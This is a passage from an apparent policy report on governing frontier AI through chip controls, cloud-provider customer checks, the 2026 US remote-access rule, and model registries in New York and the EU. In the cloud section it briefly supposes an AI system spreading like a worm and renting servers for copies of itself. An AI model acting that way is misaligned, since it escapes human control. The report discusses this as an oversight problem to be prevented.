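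*The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, states that the bill forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip, such as a kill switch, so a manufacturer could still add one by choice.

Knowing a chip's location may not help regulators much either, because someone anywhere in the world could be using it over the internet while it stays where its owner registered it. Tracking may also be impractical. According to a critique in Tech Policy Press, it isn't feasible at scale, partly because chips sit inside servers within layers of other companies' infrastructure. The H100 demonstration resolves some of the technical doubt.

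The largest legal limit, though it gets less attention than these disputes, is that the Chip Security Act, in the version Rehman quotes, applies only to chips that companies export or transfer abroad. It places no duty on a laboratory that trains a dangerous model in Texas. A government that wanted a register or records of work for safety reasons would need a new domestic law, with its own protections for trade secrets and against unreasonable searches. It would also need other countries to join, or developers could move abroad. Bernabei and colleagues note that 11 years passed between the first American plan for international control of nuclear material, in 1946, and the start of the agency that now inspects it.

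### Chip controls and the four test cases

**A large laboratory with its own data centres** is the easiest to regulate. It buys tens of thousands of traceable chips from one or two suppliers, and inspectors could check a sample of them in a day. For now, though, chip controls affect American laboratories of this kind least, because they face no barrier comparable to the export licensing that applies to foreign ones.

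A firm that rents chips abroad passes every location check because the chips never move. Epoch AI excludes such rentals from its smuggling estimates because US rules generally allowed them at the time. The data centre operator is the one that can identify the customer, and a US rule of November 2026 makes it responsible for doing so.

A small group fine-tuning a downloaded model needs very little hardware. Fine-tuning Stanford's Alpaca took three hours on eight chips, and smaller jobs run on a single gaming card. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, mostly to gamers. Registering them all would be very intrusive and bring almost no benefit, because a card fine-tuning a model looks much like one running a game.

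**Volunteers training a model on pooled computers** use some hardware that a chip register could cover and some that it would not. The Covenant-72B run needed at least 136 data-centre chips in an average round. A register could list these, although no single participant would stand out. Pluralis's volunteers used mostly consumer cards, which the register would not include. Both groups were short of chips, and free software did not make up for the shortage.

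## Cloud providers: checking the customer and the work

A rule on chip sales applies when chips change hands, but a cloud customer rents chips without ever receiving them. The cloud company buys the hardware, keeps it in its own data centre and sells time on it. The customer sends programs and data over the internet and gets back a trained model.

For years, US officials treated renting computing power as outside the export rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave that opinion in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s could therefore rent them in Malaysia. Megaspeed, the Singapore company in the smuggling cases, sold Chinese companies computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according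 to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

Renting does have one advantage for a regulator, which is that the customer has the chips only for as long as the provider allows. A provider can let a customer use 100 chips, refuse it 10,000, and cut it off the same day if the government asks. By contrast, nobody can recall a chip after exporting it, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. Egan and Heim (2023) based much of their argument in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* on this difference.

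### What a provider can see

A provider knows the name on the account, how the customer pays, and how many chips the customer uses and for how long. Providers usually bill by the *chip-hour*, which is easy to convert into operations. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 70 million chip-hours.

The provider can also measure how busy the chips are and how much data moves between them. In a large training run, thousands of chips work at a steady rate for weeks and exchange updates after every step. Chips that run a chatbot send more of their traffic to the outside world, and their workload rises and falls with the number of users through the day. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, concluded that providers could probably use such data to recognise a large training run and work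 out how much compute it used. Providers already collect most of this data, and they can collect all of it without reading the customer's files.

The purpose of the work is much harder to see. Without the customer's code and data, a provider can't check what kind of material a model is learning from or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that *confidential computing* will help. It uses hardware that encrypts a job so that even the machine's owner can't read it, and that can produce a signed statement of which program ran. A customer might then prove one fact about its training run while keeping everything else secret. The approach needs more research, and the same encryption would make it easier to hide a job from the provider.

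Jason Matheny, speaking as chief executive of the research organisation RAND, suggested in an interview that cloud companies could do "know your customer" checks to establish who is renting the chips, and "know your process" checks to establish what the chips are doing. An article describing the interview, from the Australian research centre USSC, gives the example of telling a process that designs a medicine from one that trains a cyber weapon. Heim and colleagues' account of the technology implies that this is too much to expect of providers. A provider can probably tell a huge training run from a busy website, but it mostly has to rely on the customer to declare what the run is for.

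### Egan and Heim's scheme

In 2023 American cloud companies, unlike banks, had no duty to identify their customers or report suspicious ones, even when they rented out the most advanced AI chips. Microsoft had already suggested one, and Egan and Heim worked out how it might operate:

1. The government sets a threshold in total operations, high enough to leave ordinary customers alone. It reviews the number regularly as training becomes more efficient.
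2. Providers identify the customers above the threshold, watch for fraud, keep records, and report anyone who matches a "high-risk" profile that the government has written. The government can order them to refuse service to particular customers.
3. The Commerce Department hires enough specialists to run the scheme and designs the details together with the industry.
4. The United States persuades other countries to adopt similar rules, so that customers can't simply rent elsewhere.

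Egan and Heim preferred this to a complete ban on Chinese customers, which a bill in Congress had proposed that July. They argued that a ban would cost American providers business while China built its own capacity or rented from somebody else. They would bar companies on the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist, from renting above the threshold, but still let them rent for small jobs.

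They also suggested that companies with their own data centres might have to keep the same records about their internal use. They gave a reason for identity checks that banks don't have. An AI system that spread like a computer worm might try to rent more machines for copies of itself, and a provider that required its customers to be real legal entities could stop it.

### Four roles for providers

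Heim and colleagues, who included Egan, went further the next year. They compared cloud companies to airlines, which have to keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse to let people board. They gave providers four roles:

- **Securing** the models, data and trade secrets on their machines against theft.
- **Recording** who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace a dangerous model to a real person or company.
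- **Verifying** customers' identities and a few basic facts about their work, such as the size of a training run.
- **Enforcing** the rules by limiting or cutting off customers who break them.

Verification would help most with compute thresholds, because a regulator could compare a developer's declared total with the provider's chip-hours.

Enforcement is harder to leave to providers. Heim and colleagues point out that the most advanced AI work happens at the largest cloud companies or with their close partners. Microsoft has worked with OpenAI, for example, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. A cloud company has little reason to cut off a customer that pays it billions, and it may be tempted to cut off a competitor. It would be safer if the regulator decided whom to cut off and the provider only carried out the decision.

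### The 2024 proposal and California's cluster clause

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 put part of this into American policy. It required the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. The rule that the department proposed in January 2024 would have made providers verify the identity of each foreign customer and its owners, including customers who came through foreign resellers. American customers were exempt, but providers would still have had to find out which customers were American.

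The department hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That order was the only legal basis for the reports on AI training, while the identity checks were also based on an order from the end of Trump's first term about foreign hackers who rented American servers. Heim and colleagues had wanted to extend the scheme to American customers with frontier-sized projects, since a dangerous model could just as easily come from one of them.

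A clause in California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required anyone operating a "computing cluster" to check customers of any nationality. The bill defined a cluster as machines on a very fast network with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. Before a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose. The operator would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's work quickly.

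Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because he objected to rules based on a model's size and cost. The frontier AI law that California passed a year later has no cluster clause.

### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, the United States adopted a rule on rented chips that works by restricting chip sales. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to an overseas data centre that will supply a lot of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) counted more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. Officials decide on each application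 individually.

"A lot" means more than 12,000,000 units of *total processing performance* (TPP), added up over all the chips in a single data centre or several linked ones. TPP is also the score that determines whether a chip needs an export licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres are linked if they share resources, balance work between them and replicate data as a single whole. A provider therefore can't avoid the limit by dividing one large cluster among several buildings.

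The rule also applies to chips after they are sold. If the owner of a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, the owner needs a licence, even if somebody else imported the chips. The rule still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server. This gives BIS some power over cloud companies whose only connection to the United States is the chips they use.

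Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions".

Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them. In the same document, BIS repealed Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The government had never enforced the rule.

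| Measure | Customers to identify | What triggers the duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme (2023) | Large customers of any nationality | Total operations | Proposal |
| US customer-identification rule (2024) | Foreign customers | Opening an account, with extra reports on large AI models | Unfinished when Trump revoked Biden's order |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Large customers of any nationality | Enough compute to train a model covered by the bill | Vetoed |
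| US remote access rule (2026) | Customers with headquarters or parents in Macau or embargoed countries | More than 12,000,000 TPP | In force |

The American rule is mostly a check on the customer, but one exemption depends on the kind of computing work. Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, don't count towards the licence requirement because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. They run on the same chips as language models, so a provider that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running. If the provider can't read the code, it may have little to rely on except the customer's word.

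### How much computing the limit allows

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The limit is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

At 40% utilisation, these chips would together perform

760 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations per second.

They would need a little over a year (about 3.3 × 10^7 seconds) to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and more than ten years to reach the American states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP. So the limit is low enough to keep a single provider from quietly supplying a Chinese developer with the chips for a frontier model.

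The limit still leaves room for serious work. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which 760 H100s could do in about four months. A developer that trained in 8-bit numbers could finish sooner. Fine-tuning can take far fewer chips. The group that made Alpaca used eight, and eight H100s would be about 1% of the limit.

TPP measures speed, whereas Egan and Heim would count total operations. A speed limit is easier to apply because the provider knows how many chips it is renting out when it signs the contract. But a customer can stay under the limit and keep training for as long as it likes. Like any fixed compute threshold, the limit will also need updating as training methods improve.

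### Arguments over the rule

The most awkward legal question is whether earlier data-centre projects that served Chinese companies remotely were lawful. BIS's text includes statements on this, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". Operators who relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 had good reason to think the projects were lawful. BIS's existing controls had not covered rented access, although BIS describes the rule as a "logical extension" of them.

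Sellers also have to judge what counts as knowledge. In US export law, a company can "know" something if it was aware that it was highly likely or deliberately ignored the signs, so avoiding questions isn't safe. BIS expects "robust due diligence" on customers, including anyone who owns or controls them indirectly. Companies with several sites must decide which sites are linked. Morrison Foerster suggests they consider keeping the chips they rent to Chinese customers separate from their other chips.

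The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed all this without asking for comments first, though the public has until 19 January 2027 to respond. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that, as far as the fellow knew, this had never happened with a BIS rule before.

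John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule as an important step in protecting America's lead in AI (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the next day (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

A large gap remains in the United States itself. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reported that the Commerce Department under both Biden and Trump had let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in American data centres. The new rule doesn't change this, because it covers chips that go abroad. The House has passed a separate bill that would extend export controls to remote access.

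If the aim is to keep Chinese developers from using advanced chips, it makes little sense to restrict data centres in Malaysia but allow the same service in Texas. For safety regulation, however, it is better for those developers to use data centres in Texas, because American officials can demand a provider's records there and order it to stop a job. Egan and Heim wanted to keep foreign customers on American clouds for this reason.

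### How customers could avoid the checks

The simplest method is to split the order. A Chinese developer could rent just under 760 H100s from each of eight unconnected providers, none of which would see more than an eighth of the project. It could then train one model across all eight sites with DiLoCo, the method that volunteers use to train over slow connections. With eight sites, this wastes about a third of the compute, but the developer would still reach 10^25 FLOP in about ten weeks instead of a year. BIS would first have to discover the arrangement, and might then argue that the customer had linked the data centres.

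Egan and Heim expected something like this and wanted providers to cooperate with one another and with the government. They also asked for guidance on antitrust law, since competitors who share customer information risk violating it. Alternatively, every provider could report large customers to one government office, which would add up the totals.

That office could still add up only the accounts it knew belonged to the same customer. A developer can rent through shell companies, as smugglers have allegedly done to buy chips. Banks have checked their customers for decades without getting rid of shell companies. But cloud providers should have an easier job, because they have far fewer customers of this size. At the prices Heim and Koessler used for 2024, a year on 760 H100s would cost about $7 million. A provider can afford to visit such a customer's offices and ask who is paying.

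Providers in other countries are harder to regulate. The United States can threaten to withhold chips from a Malaysian data centre, but the threat has little effect on a provider that uses Huawei's chips or doesn't plan to buy more from Nvidia. Other governments don't have this power over the chip supply. Heim and colleagues think it essential that many countries adopt the checks, because developers could otherwise move their work to wherever the checks are weakest.

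Confidentiality is easier to protect if the records cover only identity, chip-hours and the general type of job. Even these can be sensitive, since a competitor would want to know when a laboratory started its largest training run. Foreign customers may also worry about what the US government learns. Heim and colleagues accept that the scheme could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, particularly to foreign governments.

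They expect little effect on competition among providers, because their scheme would apply only to jobs that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The American limit is much lower. A small provider with 1,000 H100s could cross it with a single customer, and would then have to trace that customer's owners and perhaps apply for a licence. Amazon and Microsoft have departments for this work, but a small provider might find it cheaper to turn away every customer with a complicated ownership structure, including legitimate ones.

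### Customers that providers never meet

**A large laboratory with its own data centres** has no outside provider to check it. Egan and Heim suggest that a law could treat the laboratory as its own provider, but the laboratory would then be reporting on itself, and the regulator would have no independent record.

These rules are designed for firms that rent chips abroad, but the American remote access rule covers such a firm only if its headquarters or parent company is in a restricted country. A Canadian firm could rent 50,000 chips in Malaysia to train a frontier model, and the rule would not require anyone to ask what it was doing.

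A small group fine-tuning a downloaded model may never open a cloud account, and if it did, its orders would be far too small to attract attention.

**Volunteers training a model on pooled computers** mostly use their own machines. Some participants in a run like Covenant-72B might rent the eight chips they each contribute, but each provider would see only a small customer that occasionally uploaded a file.

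Open tools make it easier for any of these developers to leave a provider that asks too many questions. PyTorch runs the same way on any provider's Nvidia chips. Developers also save copies of a model throughout training, so they can stop in one data centre and continue from the last copy in another. A copy of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take up roughly 10 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in a little over two hours. SkyPilot, a free program that began at the University of California, Berkeley, can search many providers for available chips and restart an interrupted job elsewhere.

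A very large run is harder to move to another provider than a small one. Few providers have thousands of suitable chips free at short notice, and a developer that has written its software for Google's or Amazon's own chips would have to adapt it. One provider's refusal could therefore delay a frontier project for months, while a customer using a few hundred chips might be delayed by only an afternoon, unless the next provider also knows to refuse.

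## Registration: telling the state who is building what

Cloud providers mostly have to rely on what customers tell them about the purpose of their work. Under registration, the government asks the developer, which knows what it is building. Once the developer has filed complete and truthful information, it can continue without waiting for approval.

A registration goes to a government office, which can receive trade secrets because it doesn't have to publish them. A *transparency report*, by contrast, is for the public. Under the New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act, every frontier developer must publish one on its website when it releases a model. The report gives the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them, but the company may black out trade secrets.

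Registration, unlike licensing, does not let officials refuse permission for a model that worries them. They have to accept any complete and truthful filing, and can stop the model only if some other law lets them.

A government can register developers, models or training runs. An entry for a developer gives its name, owners and address, so the regulator knows whom to contact or take to court. An entry for a model gives its size, training data and test results, but lawmakers have to decide when an updated version counts as a new model. An entry for a training run would give the planned compute and start date. It offers the earliest warning, but plans change, and the developer can't yet know what the model will be able to do. New York registers developers, while the EU registers models, although the duty to register can begin before training ends.

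### A national registry of models

The best-known proposal dates from July 2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them, and that even the companies could only guess what their competitors were building. Gillian Hadfield is a law professor who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and Tim O'Reilly runs a technology publisher.

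They wanted each country to register models slightly more capable than GPT-4. In the United States, the registry could start as a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the model and the data themselves. They wouldn't have to run particular tests or meet any safety standard. A developer that gave inadequate or deceptive information would face substantial penalties and lose its registration.

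Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, restated the plan with a longer list of disclosures. Developers would report the training compute, the amount and sources of the data, the number of parameters, the tests they had run, and what they knew about the model's risks. Hadfield explains that the threshold marks the limit of the state's knowledge, which need not be where danger begins. This is a good answer to Cohere's complaint about arbitrary thresholds, since developers who crossed the threshold would only have to register.

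The state would keep the information confidential, as it does with tax returns. Hadfield and her co-authors contrasted this with the draft EU law of the time, which would have put details of large models in a public database. Companies can be more candid with officials if their competitors won't read the answers. But the office would hold descriptions of every leading company's training methods, which would make it an obvious target for spies. The 2023 proposal therefore called for a highly secure registry. Secrecy also makes it hard for the public to judge whether officials are doing anything useful with the information. Hadfield would leave public transparency to separate laws.

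A more detailed design came a year later from McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, with Hadfield as a co-author and Cuéllar and O'Reilly as collaborators. Their registry would record:

- the developer, and whether it publishes the weights
- the model's size, general design and functions
- the compute and hardware used to train it
- the amount, type and source of its training data
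- the security measures that protect it
- the results of the developer's tests, and how those tests worked
- how the developer monitors the model after release.

Developers would register a model before releasing it and check the entry twice a year. To reduce the paperwork, they could group models into families and keep full details only for the most capable ones. The government would run the registry itself and fine companies a percentage of their turnover for breaking the rules.

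McKernon and colleagues point out that registries are common in other industries. American food producers must register their facilities with the Food and Drug Administration. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, requires anyone who makes or imports more than a tonne of a substance a year to register it. American laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must report who has access to these materials and how the labs secure them.

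These parallels show that registration is normal, but several of the systems do much more than collect forms. Inspectors visit the laboratories to check their reports, and officials run background checks on key staff. REACH requires authorisation for the most worrying substances, which is a form of licensing. An AI registry without inspectors would resemble the list of food facilities more than the controls on pathogens.

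Two remarks in Hadfield's 2026 article are out of date. She wrote that the United States had no registration system specifically for AI, but New York has since created one. She also described open-weight models as considerably smaller than GPT-4, although Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had already used nearly twice GPT-4's estimated training compute in 2024. The second remark matters more because it was part of her reason for leaving open what to do about companies that download a model and run it themselves.

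### Making buyers check

A registry would be weak if it relied only on developers' willingness to register. The 2023 proposal would therefore have made it illegal for any company, government or individual to use the services of an unregistered model. Hadfield's newer version covers only commercial buyers. She compares them to employers, who must check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country, and to banks, which must check that a business is properly registered before opening an account for it.

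Hadfield leaves the technical design open. One simple version would work like this:

1. The registry gives each model a number, as a motor vehicle department does with cars.
2. The provider shows this number to its customers, who look it up before they sign a contract.
3. The customer's software repeats the check while the model is in use, perhaps every time it sends the model a request.
4. If officials suspend the registration, the check fails and the customer has to stop using the model.

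This spreads enforcement work over thousands of companies. It also works on foreign developers, wherever their chips are. A firm that trains its model on rented chips in Malaysia can avoid many hardware controls, but it would lose its business customers in any country where it failed to register.

The last step gives the government what Hadfield calls an "off-switch". If one developer reported a dangerous ability that other companies hadn't tested for, officials could suspend the models that might share it until somebody had checked them. They wouldn't need access to the weights or the data centre, because customers would disconnect the suspended models.

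But suspension needs a standard, which the proposal does not yet include. A law would have to specify how serious the risk must be, who decides, and how quickly the company can appeal. If officials could suspend any model they thought too risky, registration would amount to a licence that every developer gets automatically and can lose at any time, and critics of licensing would have good reason to object.

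Customers would suffer too. A hospital that had built its record-keeping around one model could lose access to that model without warning. If every request required a live check against the registry, a fault in the registry's computers could have the same effect. A sensible law would probably block new customers first and give existing ones time to switch, except in an emergency. This would slow a shutdown but make it much easier for the state to order one.

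### New York's disclosure statement

New York has adopted the simplest part of this, a register of developers. Governor Hochul signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, requires *large frontier developers* to register. These are developers above both the compute and revenue thresholds. Such a company may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. Because the rule covers development, a company needs to file before it trains a model in the state.

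The statement covers the company's names, its main address and New York offices, its owners, and three people the government can contact. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more. Few large public companies have an owner with that large a stake, so many will list no one or only a parent company. The government will therefore learn much more about who owns privately held laboratories, including any foreign investors with large stakes.

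The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information becomes materially out of date. The Department of Financial Services will divide the whole cost of running the Act among the large developers, so each one pays more if fewer register. The statute mentions "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify what they are in proportion to.

The statutory list includes nothing about the models themselves, and the public transparency report doesn't have to give training compute, parameters or data sources. On the text of the law alone, New York's officials would learn who owns 5% of a company but not how large its newest model is. But the office can ask for more, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office" and the office can add reporting duties by regulation. It could probably adopt much of McKernon and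 colleagues' list without new legislation.

Officials will get some information about risk through other channels. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, a large developer must send them a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. These summaries could be valuable because a company may use a model for months before the public hears of it. Frontier developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

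The Act exempts internal-use assessments and incident reports from the state's freedom of information law, but not disclosure statements. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, without the contact details. It isn't clear whether the ownership details will become public.

A company that fails to file, or doesn't correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. Over a year that comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". If a large developer fails to submit a required document, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Wiley counts the disclosure statement among these documents.

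Even the larger fines are small for such companies. New York's Act forbids unregistered developers to operate, but its penalty provisions are purely financial and include no procedure for suspending a model. Customers have no duty to check the register. Most companies will surely file anyway, because filing is easy and openly refusing would damage their reputation for very little gain.

The revenue threshold leaves a larger gap. It depends on sales in the previous calendar year, so a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell wouldn't have to register, even if it trained the largest model in the world. It would still have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the office would have no entry showing that the company existed. The Act also exempts academic research and the Empire AI consortium.

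DIGIT, the office in charge, opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A week later the attorney general announced a new unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that will have to register. The portal is behind a login. Two days after it opened, Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) noted that neither the law nor the state's announcement named any registrants.

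### Notifying the European Commission

In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Since developers may have to file during training, this is the closest existing system to a register of training runs. Developers send the notification to a dedicated address listed on the Commission's website.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must then show that the model meets the threshold, and may argue that it nonetheless poses no systemic risk because of some unusual characteristic. The Commission can reject that argument. If it discovers a model that nobody has notified, it can classify the model as posing systemic risk. If the Commission designates a smaller model on other grounds, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must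 give new reasons.

The Commission must keep a public, up-to-date list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have released a count of notifications. Epoch AI has counted 33 disclosed models at or above the threshold, which gives a rough idea of how long the list might be.

Notifying the EU brings further duties, which gives developers a reason to dispute their compute figures or to plan a training run that stays just below the threshold. Hadfield's registry would avoid this problem at first, because filing would bring no other duties. That advantage would shrink once legislators used the registry to decide who had to follow other rules.

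The EU's penalties are much stronger than New York's. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with $500 million in revenue, a 3% fine would be $15 million, about 40 times what New York's daily penalty would cost it over a year.

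| Scheme | What developers register | When | Who sees it | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues (2023) | Models | Before anyone uses the model | Government | Penalties and loss of registration |
| McKernon and colleagues (2024) | Models, grouped in families | Before release, then checks twice a year | Mainly government | Share of turnover |
| New York (from 2027) | Large developers | Before developing, deploying or operating a model | Government, with a public list of filers | $1,000 a day, and up to $3 million per violation |
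| EU | Models above the threshold | Within two weeks of crossing it or expecting to | Commission, with a public list of models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and limits on access |

### Feasibility, missing filings and burden

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha et al., 2023) raises doubts about whether governments have the capacity to run a registration system, whether they would notice false or missing filings, and how much work registration would make for developers. The first registration systems now offer some evidence.

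New York's office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), less than four months before the Act takes effect. A tiny staff can maintain a list of a few companies and their owners, but it could not judge whether a company had described its training data properly or chosen sensible safety tests. Even the much larger European effort has drawn criticism for its pace and resources (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

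Hadfield responds that governments would gain the missing expertise by running a registry. Officials who read filings from every leading developer would see the whole field, which no company can. This is plausible, but building expertise takes time, and the office needs some experts from the start to ask the right questions. New York at least has a way to pay for them, since the developers cover the costs.

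The best evidence on missing filings comes from a different EU duty. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, even if they are far below the threshold for systemic risk. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 summaries just after enforcement began in August. The group, which tracks these documents, thought another 20 models should have had one. If that is right, about a third of the summaries were missing, even though anyone could see who had failed to publish. The rate may fall now that the Commission can impose fines. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

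Hadfield and colleagues argue that honest companies will register, so a company that avoids such an easy duty deserves a closer look. This works only for developers that the government already knows about. AIAL could count the missing summaries only because it knew which models existed. Officials would have to find a secret project through chip or cloud records, because nobody would notice that it was missing from the register.

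False filings are a problem mostly for registers of models. A company might benefit from understating its compute or leaving out an alarming test result, and officials could not detect either from the form alone. It would gain little by lying about its address, and officials could check its owners against other corporate records.

The burden of registration looks light so far. Any company's lawyers could complete New York's statement in a few days. McKernon and colleagues ask for much more, but mostly for facts that a well-run developer would already have written down. Hadfield even counts the record-keeping as a benefit, because it would make companies keep track of what they are building.

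Overlapping state laws could burden developers more than any single form. Illinois has its own frontier AI law starting in 2027, and Wiley describes New York's as another unique state standard. For this reason, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed New York's decision to follow California's law on most points. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. If that platform could also handle registrations, a developer might file once for several states.

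Some opponents worry mainly about what registration might lead to. The 2023 proposal describes it as a foundation for licensing, for example of models that help run the power grid. Supporters can reply that a legislature would still have to vote for licensing, and that a few years of filings might show it to be unnecessary. This reply is weaker where an office can add duties by regulation, as in New York, although the office's power there covers only reporting and publication, and officials cannot require prior approval.

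### A downloaded model and a project without an owner

Buyer-side checks work best when a customer pays for access to a model on the developer's computers, because the customer has a contract and its software contacts the developer with every request. But an insurance company might instead download an open-weight model and use it to process claims on its own machines, without buying anything from the developer or contacting the developer again.

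Hadfield leaves open whether the law should require a check in this case. If the law did, the insurer could look the model up in the registry before installing it. Large companies have lawyers and auditors, so many would comply. But suspending the model's registration wouldn't stop the insurer's installed copy from running. The insurer would have to notice the suspension and delete the copy, and the government would need an audit or a complaint to find out whether it had.

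The developer may not have registered the model. A foreign company that gives its weights away earns nothing from the insurer, so it loses nothing if the insurer stops using them. European chemicals law requires importers to register substances too. Similarly, a website that hosts the model, or the first company to use it commercially, could register it on the developer's behalf. That entry would have large gaps, because outsiders rarely know how a developer trained its model.

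Modified copies would cause more trouble. If the insurer fine-tunes the model on its old claims, the new version won't be in any registry. The law could extend the original's registration to modified copies, which would be reasonable for small changes but would also cover a copy whose safety training somebody had removed. Requiring a new registration for every fine-tuned copy would leave the office with too many forms about harmless models.

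New York's Act doesn't require the insurer to register, because it didn't train the model. The developer might have to, even if it is foreign. The Act's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy, so a company that publishes weights for New Yorkers to download seems to be covered if it is above both thresholds. Collecting a fine from a company with no office or customers in the United States could be difficult, however.

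If a project has no legal owner, it is unclear who would register it. For example, hundreds of people might train a successor to Covenant-72B, about 200 times larger, without forming a company. New York's definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so the volunteers could together count as a frontier developer. With no revenue, they wouldn't count as a large developer and wouldn't have to register. They would still have to publish a transparency report and report serious incidents, but the attorney general's penalties under the Act apply only to large developers.

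A broader law could require a pooled training run to name someone who is answerable for it. Hadfield notes that corporations already register an agent to receive legal papers, so that nobody has to track down the shareholders. She proposes something similar for AI agents that act on their own in the economy. For a pooled training run, the natural candidate is whoever runs the coordinating software. The Pluralis run had a company in that role, so a regulator would know whom to contact. A project designed to avoid the law could do without such a company, or choose a coordinator in a country that doesn't cooperate.

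Buyer-side checks would give some of these projects a reason to register. If businesses could use only registered models, a project that wanted business users would have to find someone willing to register it and accept the legal responsibility. Volunteers who wanted a model only for themselves would have no such reason.

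## Licensing: permission before training or release

Licensing adds three things to registration: a standard that the developer must meet, an authority that can refuse approval, and a penalty for going ahead without approval. Without a standard, the authority can block any company it dislikes.

Lawmakers can require a licence for a training run, for the release of a finished model, or for the company itself.

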